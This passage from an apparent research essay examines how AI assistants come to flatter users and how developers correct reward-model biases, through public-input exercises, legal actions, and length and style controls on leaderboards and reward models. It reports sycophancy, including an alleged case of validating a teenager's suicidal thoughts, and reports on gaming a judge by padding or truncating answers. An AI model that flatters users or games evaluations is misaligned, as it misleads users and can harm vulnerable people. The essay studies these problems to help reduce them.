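The result was a list of 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. It rules clearly on two of the influences that developers often call biases. One principle favors "clear and concise answers", and others favor friendly and courteous answers. No principle mentions flattery. Several call for truth or facts over opinion, while another favors the answer "least likely to judge and condemn users". These principles can conflict when a user asks for approval of something unkind, and the researchers left the model to weigh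 them. The public therefore hadn't really decided how much an assistant should agree with people.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, its answer explained the evidence, while the other model's answer took no position. The researchers noticed that the public model was less polite and deferential on such questions, even though its principles called for good manners "in every scenario". They couldn't directly measure how well either model followed its principles, so they couldn't confirm that participants got what they had voted for.

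In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples instead of general rules. A third of them were in the United States, and all of them could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the *Model Spec*, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time.

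Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. The gaps were largest for political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The last gap is relevant to sycophancy, because such criticism contradicts users who believe the theories. The 80% figure is weaker support for the *Model Spec* than it appears, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model with data about human preferences. Some of the model's agreement with people may have come from that training rather than from the rules.

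A researcher and an automated system separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content but set other proposals aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It didn't show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledged that a process with so many automated parts might not be legitimate enough.

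In Coyne's terms, these participants gave evidence about preferences, and OpenAI kept the authority. This was reasonable for an early experiment, and the company was open about it. But the company begins its post by rejecting the idea that one person or institution should decide for everyone how an AI should ideally behave. By that standard, consulting people isn't enough when the same institution selects the prompts, interprets the responses and decides what to change.

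Neither exercise gave a panel real authority over flattery. To do that, a company would have to ask about flattery specifically and promise in advance to follow the result within stated safety limits. It could show a representative group the writer's weak story, the answer that praises it and the answer that criticizes it, along with evidence about how each answer tends to affect people.

### The case against democratizing AI

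The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for broad public participation in decisions about AI. In a 2023 paper, *Against "Democratizing AI"*, he argues that many of these decisions don't need special democratic approval, and that participation would duplicate institutions that already govern companies. He adds that participation takes time and money, which can create new injustices, and that participants may overlook important moral problems. He also doesn't think participation is the right remedy for the injustices that motivate its supporters. He would rather make existing government bodies more democratic.

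His first objection works well for tone. A bank doesn't need a public vote to decide how its staff greet customers, and a customer who dislikes the greeting can change banks. The objection is weaker when an assistant's advice affects people who never chose to use the assistant, or when all the leading assistants flatter in the same way. As Coyne argues, leaving such decisions to designers risks elitism and paternalism, since it puts a small, unelected group in charge of how millions of people get advice.

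Supporters of participation can also reply that existing institutions rarely rule on how much praise a weak story should get. A company will make that decision whether or not the public takes part, so the question is whether it consults anyone first. It can do that without a new branch of government.

The objections about cost and oversight are harder to answer. Li (2026) warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that participation burdens communities with explaining their values, and that those with better institutions for doing so may get better results. Random selection and payment would reduce this problem but not remove it. In OpenAI's exercise, participants judged individual answers without weighing wider risks such as large-scale political manipulation, and the company's reviewers had to consider those risks afterward. Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants deliberate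 with each other, which might help but would cost more.

But experts overlook things too. Li describes a study in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' rules. A company that consulted only its own staff might not have known about these differences. This is a good reason to collect evidence from the people affected, even for someone who agrees with Himmelreich that they shouldn't have the final say.

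### Legislatures and courts

Legislatures have two advantages over a company-appointed panel. Voters can remove legislators, and laws bind companies that never consented to them. Courts can hear from people an assistant has harmed, including those who never used it.

In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits, safety tests before release, and procedures for notifying users who had received harmful outputs of this kind. They warned that companies that failed to act might be breaking existing state laws, but their letter didn't create a new legal rule.

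Private plaintiffs sought more specific changes. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company had designed ChatGPT to validate whatever their son said, including his most self-destructive thoughts. Besides damages, they asked for a court order requiring OpenAI to check users' ages, provide parental controls and automatically end conversations about methods of suicide.

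California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, but it doesn't limit ordinary flattery.

These demands concern danger and deception, where public institutions have a strong claim to overrule both companies and users. A company can't defend an answer that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts by saying the teenager rated it highly. Courts are less suited to deciding whether an assistant should compliment a dull poem. They usually act after someone has been harmed, and one extreme case may be a poor guide to the millions of conversations in which a little encouragement does no harm.

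A legislature could try to prohibit excessive agreement in general, but it would have to say how much is excessive. On political questions, officials could use such a rule to stop assistants from agreeing with their opponents. A safer rule would require companies to disclose when and why they train against their users' ratings. The companies would still decide, but users, journalists and voters could see their decisions and object.

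## Taking an influence out of training and checking the result

After a company decides an AI should ignore an influence, it still has to remove that influence. Every method requires someone to choose which features to correct for and what the corrected result should match, and these smaller decisions can be mistaken for technical details. They are easiest to see in public rankings of AI models, because the people who run the rankings publish their formulas.

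### Correcting an AI judge's ranking

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which each model answers 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the tested model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The test's developers at first did not correct for answer length, because people had shown a similar bias toward longer answers. They reconsidered after seeing how far a model could raise its score by writing more.

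Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted the judge's choices with a formula that has separate terms for the model, the length of its answer and the instruction:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general strength, $\ell$ the length of its answer, and $s$ the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term accounts for some instructions $x$ being harder than others for the baseline $b$. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 76% of the largest possible effect, and an answer two standard deviations longer gets 96%. To correct the score, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate, as in the earlier example of the 70% vote.

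Before the correction, one version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, its score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. An older version that gave short answers rose 20 places, and a model based on Mistral, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight.

To check the result, Dubois and colleagues compared their ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which came from human votes. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena didn't yet correct for length, so its ranking still reflected whatever preference people had for longer answers. The correction therefore seems to have moved the AI judge, which exaggerated this preference, closer to human opinion. That is a good reason to reduce the effect of length,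 but it doesn't show that length should have no effect.

The length correction assumes that readers want to know how two models would compare at equal length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) objects that many requests have no well-defined right length. It also reports that a model's corrected score still ranged from 23% to 29% as its target length changed. It proposes stating a length limit in each request instead.

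A correction can also give developers a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters wherever they weren't clearly better than the baseline's. The resulting set scored 3.7% without the correction but 25.9% with it, because the formula attributed the losses to shortness. The researchers then limited how much the length term could explain, which reduced the corrected score to 12.2%.

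### Correcting people's votes

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the Bradley–Terry formula: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Their version is

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

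where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z_k$ the difference between the answers in feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ that feature's effect. For length, they divide the difference by the two answers' combined length. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520.

With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. But this time the researchers had no separate human ranking to match, because they were correcting the human votes themselves. The new ranking estimates which model people would choose if the answers looked alike, so treating it as a ranking of what people actually prefer would override their votes.

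Li and colleagues acknowledge that "the definition of a confounder is to some extent up to our interpretation". They also warn that length may go along with quality, for instance when an answer explains its reasoning step by step.

Correcting for different features produces different rankings. When LMArena added emoji and emotional tone to the features it corrected for, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began correcting some of its votes in May 2026 for an answer's position on the screen, and for the advantage a model had when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies.

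Hardly anyone would defend the influence of loading time or screen position, which are circumstances of judging, but the use of lists and a cheerful tone are parts of the answer. Even the advantage for the same company's models could reflect a reasonable wish for a consistent style within one conversation. Agreement with the user is not among the listed influences, so a model that wins votes through flattery largely keeps those votes.

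Arena appears to apply style control by default for ordinary chat. In August 2025, it announced that its search leaderboard would default to rankings without style control because style had different effects there, which implies that the chat leaderboard already used style control by default. Arena's *FAQ* still describes style control as part of the method. Arena also publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both ways, so anyone who disagrees with the default can use the other version.

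### Rater instructions and counterfactual data

Before raters judge any answers for training, a developer can instruct them to choose the shorter of two equally good ones. This is inexpensive and fair to the raters, but they still have to decide when two answers are equally good. The instruction also isn't recorded in the ratings, so another company that reuses them will find a preference for brevity and may mistake it for the public's taste.

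A developer can also keep the existing ratings and add counterfactual pairs to the reward model's training data. The labels on these pairs determine what the model learns about length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the lengthened answer in 33.7% of pairs. A reward model that matched them would give the longer answer a lead of

$$\ln\frac{0.337}{0.663}=-0.68$$

If the developer instead lets the longer answer win half of the pairs, the lead is 0. If the longer answer always loses, no finite lead fits best, because a larger penalty for the longer answer always improves the fit slightly. The final penalty then depends on how many such pairs the developer adds and when training stops, so it may be one that nobody chose.

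A more careful design varies length independently of correctness. In half of the pairs, a long correct answer beats a short wrong one, and in the other half a short correct answer beats a long wrong one. The reward model can then predict the winner from correctness but not from length. This works well for arithmetic, but for personal advice the developer first has to decide which answer is better, and that may be the question in dispute.

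Some developers have already overcorrected for reward models' bias toward longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between a wrong and a correct answer to school mathematics problems. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). DeBERTa, an older model, chose the concise correct answer 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and the padded one 83.7% of the time. All four newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, though their developers had curated the training data to prevent a bias toward length. One from the research institute AllenAI chose the concise correct answer 81.2% of the time but the padded one only 56.2% of the time. Someone who cares only about stopping padding might welcome a model that penalizes it, but not one that prefers a wrong answer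 to a padded correct one.

### Rubrics with fixed signs

A rubric-based reward model gives each criterion its own weight, so people can look up how much it rewards agreement, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model. For *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria, 89 of which they used in their experiments.

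Three smaller models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, each scored answers on the criteria and ranked the same answers with guidance from the constitution. The researchers then found the weights for the criteria that best predicted each model's rankings. To score sycophancy, each model compared an answer with new answers to the same request with the user's opinion removed, and checked whether the substance had changed.

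The constitution discourages sycophancy, but it still had a positive weight in Gemma's rankings. Its weight was near zero in Qwen3's rankings and negative in GPT-OSS's. So the written rule didn't guarantee that a model applying it would stop rewarding sycophancy.

The researchers' main remedy was to penalize sycophancy in the reward. They used the adjusted reward to select the best answers, then trained the models on those answers. To test this, they had each model rate the same text for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models, even for arguments, a type of text they had left out of training. Some of the gap remained, partly because the models scored sycophancy imprecisely.

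In a second version, Gaebler and colleagues constrained the signs of the weights so that desirable behaviors could not receive negative weights and undesirable ones could not receive positive weights. The results were similar. If fitting the rankings would give sycophancy a positive weight, the best permitted weight will usually be exactly zero. The reward model then stops rewarding sycophancy without punishing it as a penalty would.

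Fixing the sign of a weight is easy for sycophancy, because the word already implies too much agreement. The researchers made no such ruling on liberal and conservative arguments and left those weights free. Length would also be a problem, since its value depends on the request. But the rubric scores excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately, and a developer could likewise fix negative signs for padding and for missing detail without fixing one for length itself.

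Leaving a criterion out of the rubric can also remove an influence. In another experiment, the researchers altered the rankings so that job recommendations increasingly followed gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed much of this bias on to the assistants, but rubric-based models passed on little. Their rubric could penalize treating people differently by gender but had no criterion that favored either gender. Similarly, a rubric with no criterion for warmth would largely ignore warmth, and nobody would have to argue that liking warmth was a mistake.

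### When the pressure moves to another feature

Removing one influence can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with this reward:

$$\tilde r = r-\lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. They ran the training four times at each of three strengths. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

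| Measure | No penalty ($\lambda=0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda=8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

A developer who checked only length would have called this a success. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a reviewer who used only that test would also have missed the damage.

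The researchers attribute the change to the points an answer loses by expressing doubt. At the strongest setting, the penalty for a ten-token phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is 0.8 points. Fein and colleagues found that the reward model already chose correct answers 27 percentage points less often when they included such a phrase. Training without the penalty hadn't made the assistant more confident, though, so the penalty caused the change. But the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the errors, because shorter answers also leave less room for working things out, which might lower accuracy by itself.

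Length is also connected to agreement. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. Penalizing length could therefore favor agreement, although the penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

The paper sorts corrections by what happens to the trained assistant's answers.

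| Quality of the answers | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score from such a test can reliably distinguish a success from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the reviewer knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, they vary only the base model from which training starts. The test scores don't depend on the base model, so they stay the same, but the trained assistants fall into different categories. For example, if one base model's short answers tend to be careful and another's tend to be overconfident, the same reward for brevity will affect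 the two models differently.

They also proved that a reviewer can tell these outcomes apart by comparing the answers of assistants trained with and without the correction. The reviewer has to measure true quality and every unwanted feature, which is hard to do. In practice, the researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing with two different base models.

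None of the 30 published studies of corrections that the researchers surveyed reported enough to show that a correction improved answers without side effects. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, including two cases from the researchers' own retests. Another 12 reported better answers after training but didn't check for side effects across a stated list of features. The other 13 didn't measure the quality of the answers.

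In one retest, a correction for answer length seemed to work when all questions were pooled, reducing the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But when the researchers compared answers to the same question, using AlpacaEval's instructions, the four newer reward models now favored shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction. The second measure matters more because training compares answers to the same question.

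Side effects aren't inevitable. When Gaebler and colleagues changed the weights on political arguments, the assistants' harmfulness stayed fairly stable. Raising the weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, but otherwise the two adjustments were largely independent. Their method only selected among existing answers, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit the reward than the training Lamparth and colleagues used.

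### Removing agreement from a reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove agreement from five finished reward models. A reward model represents each conversation internally as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers averaged these lists for answers that agreed with a user's suggestion and for answers that didn't. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gave them an agreement direction $p$. They then subtracted the part of each list that lay along it:

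$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

They used two measures to test the result on multiple-choice questions. The caving rate is how often the reward model switches to a user's wrong suggestion on questions it answers correctly by itself. The help rate is how often a user's correct suggestion leads it to the right answer on questions it gets wrong by itself. A good reward model has a low caving rate and a high help rate. The table averages each measure over the four sets of questions.

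| Reward model | Caving before | Caving after | Help before | Help after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

Caving fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, but help also fell in 18. On one set of mathematics questions, caving by the AllenAI model rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and help fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. The researchers conclude that the models represent agreement together with useful information, so a simple subtraction removes both.

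Whether removing the direction is worthwhile depends on how often users are right. Even for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the model with the best tradeoff, caving fell by about 11 points and help fell by about 22. If both kinds of error are equally bad, removal is worthwhile only when users challenge a correct model at least twice as often as they correct a mistaken one. A developer of a medical assistant might consider caving much worse and accept the loss of help. These results come from reward model scores, not conversations with trained assistants, so they show a risk that a developer should test for.

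### A record of the ruling

Arena is a partial model for making such decisions public. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its ranking code is open, it releases some of its data, and it has logged every change of method since July 2025. The log lists each bias and Arena's correction for it, but doesn't always explain why the influence was an error.

A developer who removes an influence from training could keep a fuller record. The table lists what a reviewer should ask for, using invented entries for a length correction as an example.

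| Entry | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | What exactly did the developer remove? | Sentences that repeat an earlier point, but not relevant detail |
| Ground | Why shouldn't it count? | Raters overlooked the repetition: 41% chose the repetitive answer after a note pointed it out, compared with 62% who judged again without the note |
| Ruling | Who decided, and with what standing? | The head of the writing team, under the company's right to set a default style; raters supplied evidence only |
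| Other features | What else changed in the trained assistant? | Accuracy held steady with two base models, but justified expressions of doubt fell by a tenth, so the team added pairs that reward them and trained again |
| Correct agreement | Does the assistant still confirm what users get right? | It confirmed 97% of true claims before the change and 96% after |
| Affected users | What did they choose when they knew about the change? | 71% of 500 users chose the less repetitive version as the default |
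| Reversal | How can the company or a user undo it? | Users can ask for fuller answers; the company keeps the earlier assistant and reward model and will review the ruling in six months |

The example targets repetition because "length" would also cover useful detail. The broader the description, the more influences the developer removes without having given a reason for removing them.

A correction is harder to reverse in an assistant than in a ranking. Arena's readers can look at the uncorrected scores. OpenAI could undo its flattering update to GPT-4o in about a day because it still had the previous version. But if a company has trained newer models on a corrected model's answers, restoring the old reward model won't remove the correction from them.

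In the example, 29% of users still preferred the repetitive version after learning what the company had changed, so the company should let them keep the longer answers.
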